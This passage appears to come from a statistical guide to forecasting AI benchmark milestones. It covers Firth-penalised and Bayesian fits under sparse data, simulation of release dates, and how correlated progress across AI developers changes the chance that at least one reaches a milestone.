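where X is the table of predictors with a column of ones, and W is a diagonal matrix with p(1 − p) for each row. The determinant measures how much information the data carry about the coefficients. It falls to zero as the fitted probabilities approach 0 or 1, so the second term penalises infinite slopes. Kosmidis and Firth prove that the resulting estimates are always finite in logistic regression, provided no predictor is an exact combination of the others. They extend the result to probit regression with the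 same penalty.

For the three rated launch systems, Firth's method gives a slope of 0.70 per index point. The fitted chances of a positive score are 0.12, 0.35 and 0.69, and a system rated 168 would have a chance of 0.90. The numbers are usable, but three results can't justify much confidence in them.

The penalty also pulls probabilities towards one half, which is a serious problem for rare milestones. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2016), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, give a rough formula for the average fitted probability with k successes in N rows and p predictors:

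(k + (p + 1)/2) / (N + p + 1)

With one success among 20 systems and one predictor, Firth's method gives an average forecast of 9%, compared with an observed rate of 5%. Puhr and colleagues propose two corrections that bring the average back to the observed rate. The simpler one keeps Firth's slopes and re-estimates only the intercept by maximum likelihood. In the three-system example, it lowers the forecast for a rating of 168 from 0.90 to 0.87. But if a milestone has never happened, the observed rate is zero and the correction sets every forecast to zero.

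Software can fail to find a finite estimate even when one exists. *Comparing Variable Selection and Model Averaging Methods for Logistic Regression* (Sekulovski, Bartoš et al., 2025) tested 28 methods on simulations based on 11 real data sets. Where there was separation, Firth's method ranked eighth and failed in 29.7% of cases. The top-ranked method, a variant of the LASSO (which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients), failed almost as often. Those tests involved choosing among many predictors, so a forecaster with one or two may well see fewer failures.

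Köll and colleagues derive a Firth-type correction for the Tobit model. In their example with 100 simulated observations, a predictor with a true effect of −10 separates the data. Maximum likelihood gives −11.2 with a standard error of about 60,000, and the correction gives −4.2 with a standard error of 0.9. The corrected estimate is finite, but its usual 95% interval, about −6.0 to −2.5, excludes the true value. Dropping the predictor is worse because it raises the estimate for a correlated predictor from 0.7 to 2.1, when the true effect is 1. The example has plenty of positive outcomes, so it doesn't show that the correction would stop σ from collapsing when there is only one.

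### Priors, borrowed values and pooling

A Bayesian fit multiplies the likelihood by a prior, which is a probability distribution over the parameters that is chosen before seeing the data. Rescaling the product so that it integrates to one gives the posterior distribution. If the prior is too vague, the product's integral may be infinite, in which case the posterior doesn't exist.

*Scalable Variable Selection and Model Averaging for Latent Regression Models* proves that a Tobit posterior exists if and only if at least two scores are uncensored, under these conditions:

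- The prior on the intercept is flat, and the prior on the variance σ² is proportional to 1/σ².
- The slopes have a normal prior with mean zero and covariance g·σ²·(XᵀX)⁻¹, where X holds the centred predictors and g is a fixed positive number (the paper uses the number of observations).
- No predictor is constant or an exact combination of the others.

The FrontierMath Erdős launch record has only one uncensored score, so this posterior doesn't exist. Two successes would be enough for it to exist, because the slope prior depends on σ and makes steep lines improbable when σ is small, though two may not be enough for maximum likelihood. But with exactly two, the posterior for σ has such a heavy upper tail that its mean is infinite, so a third success or a more informative prior is still badly needed.

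The yes-or-no equation of a hurdle model needs less. Under the same kind of prior, a probit posterior exists if there is at least one success and one zero. With only one success, though, the size equation would still have only one score to fit.

**Weakly informative priors** rule out absurd values but otherwise influence the estimate as little as possible. Puhr and colleagues describe a popular choice for logistic regression, a Cauchy distribution centred on zero. Sekulovski and colleagues warn that its heavy tails can cause problems under separation. The likelihood is nearly flat for very steep slopes, so the posterior keeps the prior's tail and, like the Cauchy distribution itself, may have no mean. A normal prior avoids this problem.

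The forecaster can fix σ at a value from a related benchmark with more positive scores, preferably on the logit scale, because the spread in percentage points depends heavily on the score level. This stops σ from collapsing, but the slope also needs a prior. With σ fixed at 4 points, the Tobit likelihood for the three rated systems still keeps rising as the slope goes to infinity, although it gains only about 4% beyond a slope of 5 points per index point.

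**Pooling across benchmarks.** The forecaster can treat the slope on the sparse benchmark as a draw from the distribution of slopes on other benchmarks. The three slopes borrowed earlier were 0.08, 0.21 and 0.31 per index point on the logit scale. A normal distribution fitted to their logarithms has a median of 0.17 and a 95% range from 0.04 to 0.68. Three slopes are too few to estimate that distribution precisely, and allowing for this widens the 95% range to a factor of about 32 either side of the median, so a forecaster should use dozens of benchmarks. Liu and colleagues allowed for uncertainty about the distribution in their bank forecasts by putting a prior on it, and they recommend this for interval and probability forecasts.

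Firth's method is a reasonable choice for predicting only whether the next system will score above zero, provided there are at least a few successes. Pooling with full posterior simulation is better for forecasting a milestone date, because the date depends on the slope and most of the information about the slope comes from other benchmarks. A fixed σ is most useful for checking how much the answer changes when σ is doubled or halved.

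### Choosing a prior by simulating scores

A prior on a slope or a logit is hard to judge directly. It is easier to draw parameters from it, simulate a set of benchmark scores from each draw, and check whether the scores look believable.

Priors that sound vague often fail this check. If the logit of a system's success rate has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, about 65% of draws put the success rate below 1% or above 99%. If a Tobit slope has a normal prior with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points per index point, half the draws move the latent average by more than 100 percentage points in a year when the index rises by 15, and half of those moves are downwards.

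*Logistic regression models* (2025) chooses a prior by the probabilities it implies. With three predictors, it gives each of the four coefficients a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.907. If the predictors are standardised, the logit then has about the same variance as it would if the probability were uniform between 0 and 1. In simulations with 50 observations, this prior gave smaller errors than a vague one for every coefficient, and the advantage shrank at 100 observations. But a uniform prior is too optimistic for a hard milestone, because it gives an even chance that the success rate is above 50%. *Progression to the mean* (2026) notes that the Jeffreys prior, which corresponds to Firth's penalty, similarly pulls probabilities towards one half. A prior centred on a low probability would be a better choice.

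The pooled slopes do better. Starting from a score of 2.9%, a slope of 0.17 raises the expected score to about 28% after 15 index points. The ends of the narrower range, 0.04 and 0.68, give about 5% and nearly 100%, which is wide but not absurd. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 31% to 88% during 2026, partly because problems were corrected. That is a rise of 2.8 on the logit scale, close to the 2.6 that a slope of 0.17 implies for a year. The prior should be checked against other benchmarks such as Tier 4, because adjusting it until it reproduces the FrontierMath Erdős launch scores would use those scores twice.

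### Showing how far the forecast depends on the prior

The next table applies four slopes to a future system rated 172, about five months away at the recent pace of progress. Each slope is paired with its best-fitting difficulty, and the system attempts 68 equally hard conjectures. The slope of 0.15 is invented, as before.

| Slope | Likelihood of the launch scores, relative to the steepest slope | Chance that a system rated 172 scores at least 10% |
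|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.02% |
| 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.5% |
| 0.21 | 0.77 | 4% |
| 0.31 | 1.00 | 47% |

The launch scores are only twice as likely under the steepest slope as under the flattest, but the two slopes' forecasts differ by a factor of nearly 2,000. With equal prior weights on all four slopes, the forecast after using the launch scores is about 17%. Prior weights of 40%, 40%, 15% and 5%, from flattest to steepest, give 5%, and weights of 5%, 15%, 40% and 40% give 24%. A forecaster should publish a range like this alongside the main number.

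It also helps to compare each parameter's posterior with its prior. If they are nearly the same, the data have added almost no information about that parameter. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted a curve in which ability becomes infinite at a finite date. The posterior for that date barely moved from the prior, even with far more data than a sparse benchmark provides.

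### Intervals that don't rely on a large sample

The usual 95% interval, the Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It assumes that the log-likelihood is roughly a parabola around its peak. Under separation the log-likelihood has no peak, so the reported standard error depends mostly on when the software stopped iterating.

Firth's method gives a finite standard error, but the interval built from it can still mislead. For the three rated systems, the interval runs from −1.1 to 2.5 per index point, so it excludes steeper slopes even though the fit keeps improving as the slope increases. Kosmidis and Firth explain that this is unavoidable because, with fixed predictors, there are only finitely many possible sets of yes-or-no results. The interval's upper end therefore has a maximum, and the interval will always miss a true slope above it. Intervals based on the profile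 of Firth's penalised likelihood have the same flaw.

A simple bootstrap draws rows at random with replacement, refits the model each time, and uses the spread of the estimates to measure uncertainty. With five launch systems and one success, 33% of the resamples contain only zeros. In the rest, the only positive score is the same 2.9%, so they can't show how much positive scores vary. Resampling can't fix separation either, because every resample of separated data is also separated or has only one kind of outcome. Simulating new data from the fitted model is no better if the fit has collapsed to σ = 0, because the model then produces the same scores every time.

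A profile likelihood interval works even when the log-likelihood isn't shaped like a parabola. For each possible slope, the forecaster finds the other parameter values that fit best, and keeps the slope if the log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the highest value it can approach. In the lake survey, this method correctly gave the fee coefficient no upper limit. For the three rated systems, the interval for the logistic slope runs from very close to zero to infinity.

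The lower end of that interval is too optimistic. It makes a slope of zero seem barely compatible with the data, with a p-value of about 0.05. But if ratings were irrelevant, the one success would still come from the highest-rated of the three systems a third of the time. The 1.92 cut-off comes from large-sample theory, and three systems are far too few for it to be reliable.

In posterior simulation, which doesn't rely on that theory, the forecaster draws many sets of parameters from the posterior, calculates the milestone probability from each, and reports the average and the spread. If the data don't put an upper limit on the slope, the prior does, so the sensitivity check above still matters.

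### From a fitted model to a date

For a single developer, the forecaster can turn the posterior into a date by simulating many possible futures:

1. Draw one set of parameters from the posterior.
2. Simulate the developer's release dates, for example from its past gaps between releases. Decide at random whether each system gets an official test, and add a delay before publication.
3. Simulate a score for each tested system.
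4. Record the publication date of the first score that reaches the milestone, or record that none did before the forecast ends.
5. Repeat thousands of times. The probability of the milestone by a given date is the share of futures that have reached it by then.

With 10,000 simulated futures, the random error in a probability of about 26% is 0.4 percentage points. More simulations would not reduce the much larger uncertainty about the model and the prior.

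Some quantities should stay the same throughout a simulated future, while others should change with each release.

| Quantity | When to draw it |
|---|---|
| Intercept, slope and σ | Once per future |
| The developer's own level and average release rate | Once per future |
| The part of a system's deviation from the trend that its successor inherits | Carried from one release to the next |
| Luck in a test, and the exact gap before a release | Afresh for each release |

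The simulation should also include the benchmark's rules. For example, Epoch AI can leave out conjectures that were solved before a new system's training cutoff. If it left out all 17 that had been solved by 29 October, a system would have to solve 6 of the remaining 51 conjectures to score 10%, instead of 7 of 68.

### Why one developer's releases are not independent

Suppose a developer will release three systems, with chances of 5%, 10% and 20% of reaching a milestone. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

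1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.316, or 32%

But these three chances are averages over uncertain parameters, and all three releases share the same parameters. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the benchmark is within reach and a 75% chance that it is much harder.

| | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach (25%) | 17% | 34% | 68% | 82% |
| Much harder (75%) | 1% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
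| Average | 5% | 10% | 20% | 26% |

The average chances are still 5%, 10% and 20%, but the chance of at least one success is 26%. In a more extreme case, that chance could be as low as 20%, the same as for the third release alone.

Drawing new parameters for each release gives the 32% again. The developer gets three separate chances of facing an easy benchmark, so 58% of the simulated futures include at least one release for which the benchmark is within reach. The true figure is 25%, because there is only one benchmark and its difficulty doesn't change between releases. In a correct simulation, early failures lower the chances of later releases. If the first two fail, the third's chance of success falls from 20% to 14%.

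Treating releases as independent overstates the chance of at least one success, and the error grows with the number of releases. If twelve releases each have a 10% chance of success, independence gives a 72% chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose instead that there is a 25% chance the benchmark is within reach, in which case each release has a 34% chance of success, and that otherwise it is much harder and each release has a 2% chance. The average chance per release is still 10%, but the chance of at least one success is 41%.

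Redrawing always overstates the chance when the same parameter values raise or lower every release's chances together. It could understate the chance if a change in the parameters raised some releases' chances and lowered others', for instance if a steeper slope made early releases less likely to succeed and later ones more likely. This is less of a concern when all the releases lie beyond the data, because a steeper slope then usually raises all their chances.

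Successive systems can also inherit specific strengths. The extra attempts that Adamczewski and Bloom report are all from one system, GPT-6 Astra, but they show that successes can be repetitive. On a first look, its two disproofs of conjecture 1 were essentially the same argument, and its six disproofs of conjecture 74 amounted to three distinct arguments. A minor update to a system would probably succeed and fail on mostly the same conjectures. If two releases each have a 10% chance of reaching a milestone and the second is nearly a copy of the first, the chance that at least one reaches it is close to 10%, compared with 19% if they were independent.

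Suppose the results for the three releases in the table are published in months 3, 7 and 11. The chance of reaching the milestone is 5% by month 3, 14% by month 7 and 26% by month 11. If one of the releases reaches it, the average date is about month 8, but quoting that date alone would hide the 74% chance that none of them does. Similarly, the updated METR analysis leaves the curve that levels off out of its table of crossing dates, because that curve almost never reaches the thresholds. A forecast should therefore give the probability for each date, including the probability that the milestone is not reached before the forecast ends.

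## Combining several developers: what independence assumes

Any developer can be the first to reach a frontier milestone, so a forecast has to combine the chances of several developers. In doing so, forecasters can easily assume independence twice without noticing. The first time is when they fit a model that treats every past result as separate evidence, which assumes that the errors in those results are independent. If they aren't, the forecast interval is usually too narrow. Forecasters then assume that future successes are independent when they multiply the developers' chances of failure, and a mistake there changes the headline probability that at least one developer succeeds.

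### When past results share their errors

Suppose a record has 24 results, six from each of four developers, and that the errors of any two results from the same developer have a correlation of 0.3. The usual standard error counts 24 separate pieces of evidence, which is too many. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, in *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, give the ratio of the true variance to the reported one when all groups are the same size:

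1 + (M − 1)·ρ

Here M is the number of results per group, and ρ is the correlation between the contributions that two results in the same group make to the estimate. For the average score, the ratio is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5, so the true standard error is about 1.6 times the reported one. The 24 results give about as precise an estimate as 10 independent ones would.

For a regression slope, ρ depends on the predictor as well as the errors. Systems released in the same quarter have the same date, so anything that raised all their scores makes a slope over time less certain. With four systems a quarter and a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, the slope's true standard error is 26% larger than the reported one.

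Lasting differences between developers may matter less for the slope. If every developer releases one system each quarter, those differences cancel out of the slope estimate, and a fit that ignores them gives too wide an interval for the slope. The differences still make the height of the line uncertain, and they bias the slope if the stronger developers entered later.

A latent-score model can include both kinds of shared error:

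y*ⱼₜ = a + b·t + uⱼ + vₜ + eⱼₜ

The developer effect uⱼ is how far developer j's systems usually lie above or below the trend. The date effect vₜ raises or lowers every system released at time t, and eⱼₜ is specific to one system.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fit a regression to 809 language models. It predicts the logit of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, from its developer, its release period and the logarithm of its training computation. Developer effects account for about 14% of the variation across all the models, and for up to 34% in samples restricted to the major developers. Even after allowing for developer and release period, among the major developers' models, one at the 90th percentile turns computation into performance 41 times as efficiently as one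 at the 10th.

If every date has its own freely estimated effect, the model can't separate those effects from the slope b, and even good estimates for past quarters don't give the effect for next quarter. The forecaster can instead treat date effects as random draws, estimate how much they vary, and draw a new one for each future date.

Developer effects can also be modeled as random draws, but a few developers give little information about how much those effects vary. Assuming a normal distribution, even if the effects of four developers were known exactly, the 95% interval for the standard deviation would run from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate.

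### Resampling whole developers

Another remedy is to resample developers instead of results. The cluster bootstrap draws developers with replacement, keeping all of each one's results together, and refits the model to each resample. MacKinnon and colleagues note that this works with many types of model, so a forecaster can use it with a Tobit or hurdle model.

Resampling developers works badly when there are few of them. If one of four developers has all the successes, 32% of the resamples leave it out and contain only zeros. The FrontierMath Erdős launch record has only two developers. A quarter of its resamples contain Anthropic's zeros twice, a quarter contain OpenAI's results twice, and the other half reproduce the original table.

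In a regression, the wild cluster bootstrap keeps the predictors fixed and randomly flips the signs of each developer's residuals as a block. With four developers, there are only 2⁴ = 16 possible sign patterns. Each pattern and its mirror image give equally extreme results, so a two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/16, or 12.5%, however strong the trend. *Wild Bootstrap for Instrumental Variables Regressions with Weak and Few Clusters* (2021) reports a similar limit for a related type of regression, where tests need at least five informative groups at the 10% level and six at the 5% level.

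Reaching the minimum number isn't enough either. *Randomization Inference* (2024) notes that with few groups, the method appears to need predictors with similar distributions in every group. Benchmark data could easily violate this condition, for example if one developer has been releasing systems for years and another for only a few months.

With so few developers, it is more useful to leave out one at a time and publish every fit. On FrontierMath Erdős, the record without OpenAI is all zeros, so all the evidence of progress comes from one developer.

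All these methods still assume that different developers' errors are independent. Date effects break that assumption. A shared tester can also break it, as in Costa's audit, where most of the quantitative events came from one measurement programme.

### Combining the chances

For the future, the forecaster usually wants the chance that at least one developer reaches the milestone by some date. Let pⱼ be developer j's chance, after combining its own releases as described earlier. The developer fails with probability 1 − pⱼ. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that they all fail is the product of these probabilities, so

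P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − ∏(1 − pⱼ)

With four developers at 20% each, this gives 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The chance that all four succeed is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

Now suppose that a common factor affects all four, such as whether current training methods can produce long original proofs. If they can, each developer has a 35% chance, and if they can't, each has a 5% chance. The two cases are equally likely, so each developer's overall chance is still 20%. The chance of at least one success is

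½(1 − 0.65⁴) + ½(1 − 0.95⁴) = ½(0.821) + ½(0.185) = 0.50

and the chance that all four succeed is ½(0.35⁴) + ½(0.05⁴), or 0.75%.

| Developers that succeed | Independent | Common factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 50% |
| One | 41% | 28% |
| Two | 15% | 16% |
| Three | 2.6% | 5.6% |
| Four | 0.16% | 0.75% |

The expected number of successes is 0.8 in both columns. The common factor makes successes cluster, so more futures have none. Assuming independence would therefore overstate the chance of at least one success and greatly understate the chance that every developer succeeds. In this example, the correlation between any two developers' outcomes is only 0.14, but the chance that all four succeed is nearly five times as high as under independence.

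With a common factor, each result also changes the forecast for the other developers. If one developer succeeds, the favourable case becomes 87.5% likely, and each rival's chance of success rises from 20% to 31%. If that developer fails, each rival's chance falls to 17%. Under independence, it stays at 20% either way.

However the developers' outcomes depend on each other, the chance that at least one succeeds lies between the largest individual chance and the sum of the individual chances. For four developers at 20% each, that range is 20% to 80%.

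The range is narrower when one developer is far ahead. If one has a 50% chance and the other three have 10% each, the combined chance is between 50% and 80%, and independence gives 64%. The earlier illustrative forecast for FrontierMath Erdős assumed independence to combine chances of 42% and 11% into 48%. Under any form of dependence, the result would be between 42% and 53%. The 42% estimate is much more uncertain than that range.

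### Uncertainty about the benchmark is shared too

Developers' outcomes can be dependent in a forecast even if the companies share no methods, staff or data, because they all face the same benchmark and the forecaster doesn't know how hard it is.

The earlier forecast for a system rated 172 shows how large this effect can be. The system's chance of scoring at least 10% on FrontierMath Erdős ranged from 0.02% to 47% across four possible slopes, with an average of about 17%. Suppose four developers each release such a system.

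| Assumption | At least one reaches 10% | All four reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 17% each | 53% | 0.09% |
| One unknown slope shared by all four | 36% | 1.7% |

As with one developer's successive releases, the second row is the correct calculation, provided that the results are independent once the slope is known.

In each simulated future, all developers should therefore share the same difficulty, slope and date effects, and only their own levels and luck should vary separately. Any other common factor the forecaster adds should represent only influences that these shared parameters leave out, or the model will count the same dependence twice.

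### Three ways to model dependence

The example with two equally likely cases is a simple version of a shared random effect. A more general version lets the common factor Z take any value:

logit(pⱼ) = aⱼ + Z, with Z ~ N(0, τ²)

The developers are independent once Z is known, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − E[∏(1 − pⱼ(Z))]

where E is the average over Z. Because a higher Z raises every developer's chance, this can never exceed what the independence formula gives for the same average chances. In a Tobit model, the date effect vₜ plays the role of Z.

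A common shock is a single event that makes every developer succeed, such as the publication of a method that solves most of the benchmark. If it has probability c, and developer j would otherwise succeed independently with probability rⱼ, then

1 − pⱼ = (1 − c)(1 − rⱼ)

A waiting-time model can include the same idea as a shared hazard added to each developer's own.

A copula is a function that joins separate probabilities into a joint distribution without changing any of them. The Gaussian copula gives each developer a normally distributed variable, correlates these variables, and counts a success when a developer's variable passes a cut-off set to match that developer's probability of success. The copula can also join distributions of dates, so each developer can keep the waiting-time model that suits it.

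The next table applies these models to four developers at 20% each.

| Model | At least one succeeds | All four succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 59% | 0.16% |
| Common factor, 35% or 5% | 50% | 0.75% |
| Gaussian copula, correlation 0.3 | 50% | 1.5% |
| Gaussian copula, correlation 0.6 | 41% | 4.6% |
| Common shock, c = 5% | 52% | 5.1% |
| Complete dependence | 20% | 20% |

The two-case common factor and the Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.3 give the same chance of at least one success, but the copula makes it twice as likely that all four developers succeed. The common shock gives nearly the same chance of at least one success as those two models, but makes success by all four several times more likely. So the choice of model matters less for forecasting the frontier result than for forecasting when a capability becomes widespread.

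### Data that could estimate the dependence

The ideal record would list many past milestones and which developers reached each one by a fixed date. With four developers, each milestone provides six pairs of outcomes. If the true correlation between developers' outcomes were 0.14, as in the two-case example, it would take about 34 milestones to put the estimated correlation two standard errors above zero. Those milestones would have to come from different benchmarks and periods, because thresholds on the same benchmark tend to be reached at around the same time.

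FrontierMath: Open Problems, the benchmark of unsolved problems described earlier, could provide another kind of evidence. Epoch AI usually tests flagship systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and runs each system four times on every problem (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). Repeated runs let a forecaster separate luck in a single attempt from real differences between systems, and then check whether the three developers' systems solve the same problems.

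That check would measure shared difficulty across problems, but not how much the developers' overall progress moves together over time, because systems tested in the same season all share one value of the date effect. A dense index with several years of ratings is better for that. The forecaster can fit a trend, calculate how far each developer was from it in each quarter, and correlate those gaps between developers.

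### How closely developers' progress moves together

The developers buy chips from some of the same suppliers, train on much of the same public text, hire from one another and read the same papers. Some of the effects of this overlap are measurable.

Computation is the clearest example. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the best MMLU-Pro score in their earliest period to training computation, and 88% in their latest. The computation used to train the top model grew almost 5,000-fold between those periods. If all developers depend on the same growth in chip supply, a shortage would slow them together. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing faster in 2023.

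But the shares of 77% and 88% come from one top model per period, and the data end in March 2025, when few reasoning models had been released. Each developer also partly chooses how much computation to use, so a company that raises more money than its rivals can move ahead of a shared trend.

The change of pace in 2024 is more direct evidence of a date effect. Epoch AI notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and the leading developers' growing focus on reinforcement learning (training by reward). From their best systems of early or mid-2024 to their best of late 2025, OpenAI gained 15.0 index points a year, Google 14.6 and Anthropic 13.5. Each rate depends on two uncertain ratings, so the rates may be so close partly by luck, but we would expect them to vary more if the developers had sped up independently.

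Announcements also suggest that developers' advances are not independent. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported new mathematical results from OpenAI in September and noted that Anthropic and Google had also announced advances. Announcements are less reliable evidence, though, because companies choose when to make them and may hurry to match a rival.

### Evidence from shared errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices.

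More accurate models agreed more often on their shared errors. In the regression for the 71 models, two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on about 74% of their shared errors. Having the same developer adds only about 2 percentage points. This suggests that two leading systems are more alike than a random pair, and that clustering results by developer would miss most of the similarity.

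Forecasters should be careful about applying these percentages to milestones, because an open conjecture has no tempting wrong option that draws different systems to the same answer. The chance of a first success depends on how often every system fails at once.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that all 15 models tested failed on 1.6% of the multiple-choice questions. If each model had an independent 50% chance of answering each question correctly, all 15 would have failed on only 0.003%. Having several models was still useful. The best model failed on 9.5% of the questions, and at least one other model was right on about five-sixths of those, although some of those successes must have been lucky guesses.

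The correlation is also high for errors in forecasting world events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave 568 questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. By the variance formula above, averaging three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 reduces variance about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

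Some of the agreement in all these studies comes from questions that are hard or misleading for everyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) removes some of this by comparing two models' agreement with a baseline estimated from the other models' wrong answers. That makes sense for testing whether two particular models are unusually similar, but a milestone forecast should keep the shared difficulty, because a benchmark that is hard for everyone lowers the chance that any developer succeeds.

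### The first solution on FrontierMath: Open Problems

The best-documented case of several developers reaching the same mathematical result is a problem about hypergraphs, which are collections of sets drawn from a pool of points. The task was to build hypergraphs with a certain property that were larger than those the best known construction produced. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Will Brian and Paul Larson posed the underlying conjecture in a 2019 paper and tried several times to settle it without success.

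Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got the first solution from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, and Brian confirmed it. Epoch AI then gave the problem to six other systems, four times each, with the same software, and reports the results in *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*.

| System | Developer | Solved, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1 |
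| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 0 |

Three developers' systems became able to solve a problem that its authors had been unable to solve for years, and they did so in nearly the same generation. The previous systems from OpenAI and Anthropic failed every time, and Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available to test. If three of the six systems had been chosen at random as the ones able to solve the problem, the chance of choosing the newer system from each developer would have been 1 in 20.

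This is good evidence that developers can reach the same result around the same time, but it doesn't show how often they do. Epoch AI ran the comparison because one system had already solved the problem, and choosing a problem this way selects for one near the edge of current ability. Four failures are also compatible with a true success rate of up to 53%, so some older systems might have succeeded with a few more tries. Epoch AI removed the problem from the benchmark on 31 July 2026 because it wasn't notable enough, and harder problems may behave differently.

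The solved problems on FrontierMath Tier 4 show a similar overlap. By October 2025, earlier systems had solved eight of its 48 problems at least once. New runs of GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy then solved all eight again and only one more, according to Epoch AI. Nine problems drawn at random from the 48 would include those eight about once in 42 million draws, or about once in 480,000 if only 29 problems were sound, as the later correction suggests. The order in which problems are solved therefore depends heavily on the problems.

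### Reasons to expect some independence

A new system often has a few successes of its own even when most of its successes overlap with those of other systems. GPT-5 Pro solved the one new problem from those runs in both of its runs, and no other system had ever solved it. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved four problems that no system had solved before, as The Decoder reports. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports another such problem.

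The results don't suggest that OpenAI's exclusive access to 28 of the 48 problems gave it an advantage over other developers. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see, a difference that could be due to chance.

Developers also differ in what their systems do well. Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra a record rating of 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. On FrontierMath Erdős, both Claude systems failed to resolve the two conjectures that GPT-6 Astra resolved reliably, though they had only one attempt at each. A forecaster should therefore give developers different chances on a mathematics benchmark, and shouldn't assume that developers with strong general ratings will succeed at nearly the same time.

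Secret methods and choices about what to train on probably explain some of these differences. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a set of difficult mathematics questions, the efficiency gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics. Such targeting would make success on a mathematics milestone less dependent on the general trend.

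### How far apart the developers are

The lag between developers determines how dependent their outcomes look over a given period. If all developers reach each level within a year of one another, their outcomes will look nearly identical over five years but may look unrelated over three months.

The table uses Epoch AI's published ratings of systems released up to December 2025. OpenAI was the first to reach each of the four levels, and the other columns show how many months later each rival got there.

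| Rating | OpenAI's date | Google | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | September 2024 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| 140 | December 2024 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 145 | April 2025 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 150 | August 2025 | 3.4 | not yet | not yet |

Most of the lags are between two and six months, and the order of the followers changes from row to row. Anthropic was second to reach 140 but last of the four to reach 145. The two missing lags are censored, meaning we know only that they exceed four months. Claude Opus 4.5 missed the 150 mark by 0.07 points, so small errors in the ratings can change a lag a lot. A typical rating error of 2.4 points equals nearly two months of progress.

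The measured lags also depend on the choice of date. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI announced o3, the system that reached 145, in December 2024, almost four months before releasing it. Using announcement dates for OpenAI and release dates for everyone else would nearly triple Google's lag at that level.

Since February 2024 the index has had a new leader 17 times, and a system has typically stayed first for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder. GPT-4 had led for about a year. Scores rise by only about 2 index points in seven weeks, so the leading developers are nearly level and small advantages can decide who is first. This supports a model with a strong common factor plus some independent luck for each developer.

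Developers outside the leading group are further behind. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the average lag of Chinese models behind the US frontier at seven months since 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind closed ones since January 2026. The gap is six to seven months for cybersecurity skills, so the same lag can't be used for every subject.

A common way to calculate such a lag is to take a follower's release date and subtract the earliest date on which a leader scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses this method on another capability index and finds that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. Because the method leaves out levels the follower has not yet reached, it can underestimate the average lag.

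A forecaster can use lags directly by simulating the date the leader reaches the milestone and adding a random lag for each follower. In that model, developers that always follow don't change the chance of a first success, but under the independence formula every added developer raises it, even one that has never led on anything.

The evidence seems strong enough to reject plain independence for the leading developers, but none of it gives a value of τ or of a copula's correlation for a benchmark like FrontierMath Erdős. A reasonable forecast would treat the benchmark's unknown difficulty as the same for all developers, add a modest common factor, and report how the answer changes when that factor is removed or doubled.

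### Imitation and lost prizes

The models above leave out any effect that one developer's success has on the others. With a common factor, a success is evidence about the rivals' chances but doesn't change them. But rivals can learn from a published solution that the problem is solvable, and sometimes how to solve it.

Quanta Magazine reports that within days of one AI solution to an Erdős problem, related techniques had helped to solve other important math problems. A method can therefore spread much faster than developers can train new systems.

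Suppose that four developers each have a hazard of 0.02 a month. The first success takes 12.5 months on average. The second comes an average of 16.7 months later if the other three developers' hazards stay the same, but only 5.6 months later if they imitate the first developer and their hazards triple. Imitation does not affect the date of the first success, so the forecaster needs to model it only if the milestone concerns a second or later developer.

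If several developers reached past milestones in quick succession because they copied the first, a common-factor model will attribute the clustering to a high correlation and give too low a chance of at least one success on the next milestone. To distinguish copying from a common factor, the forecaster needs to know whether the later developers had already started to succeed before the first result became public. This is harder to check when solutions are released in batches on a single day.

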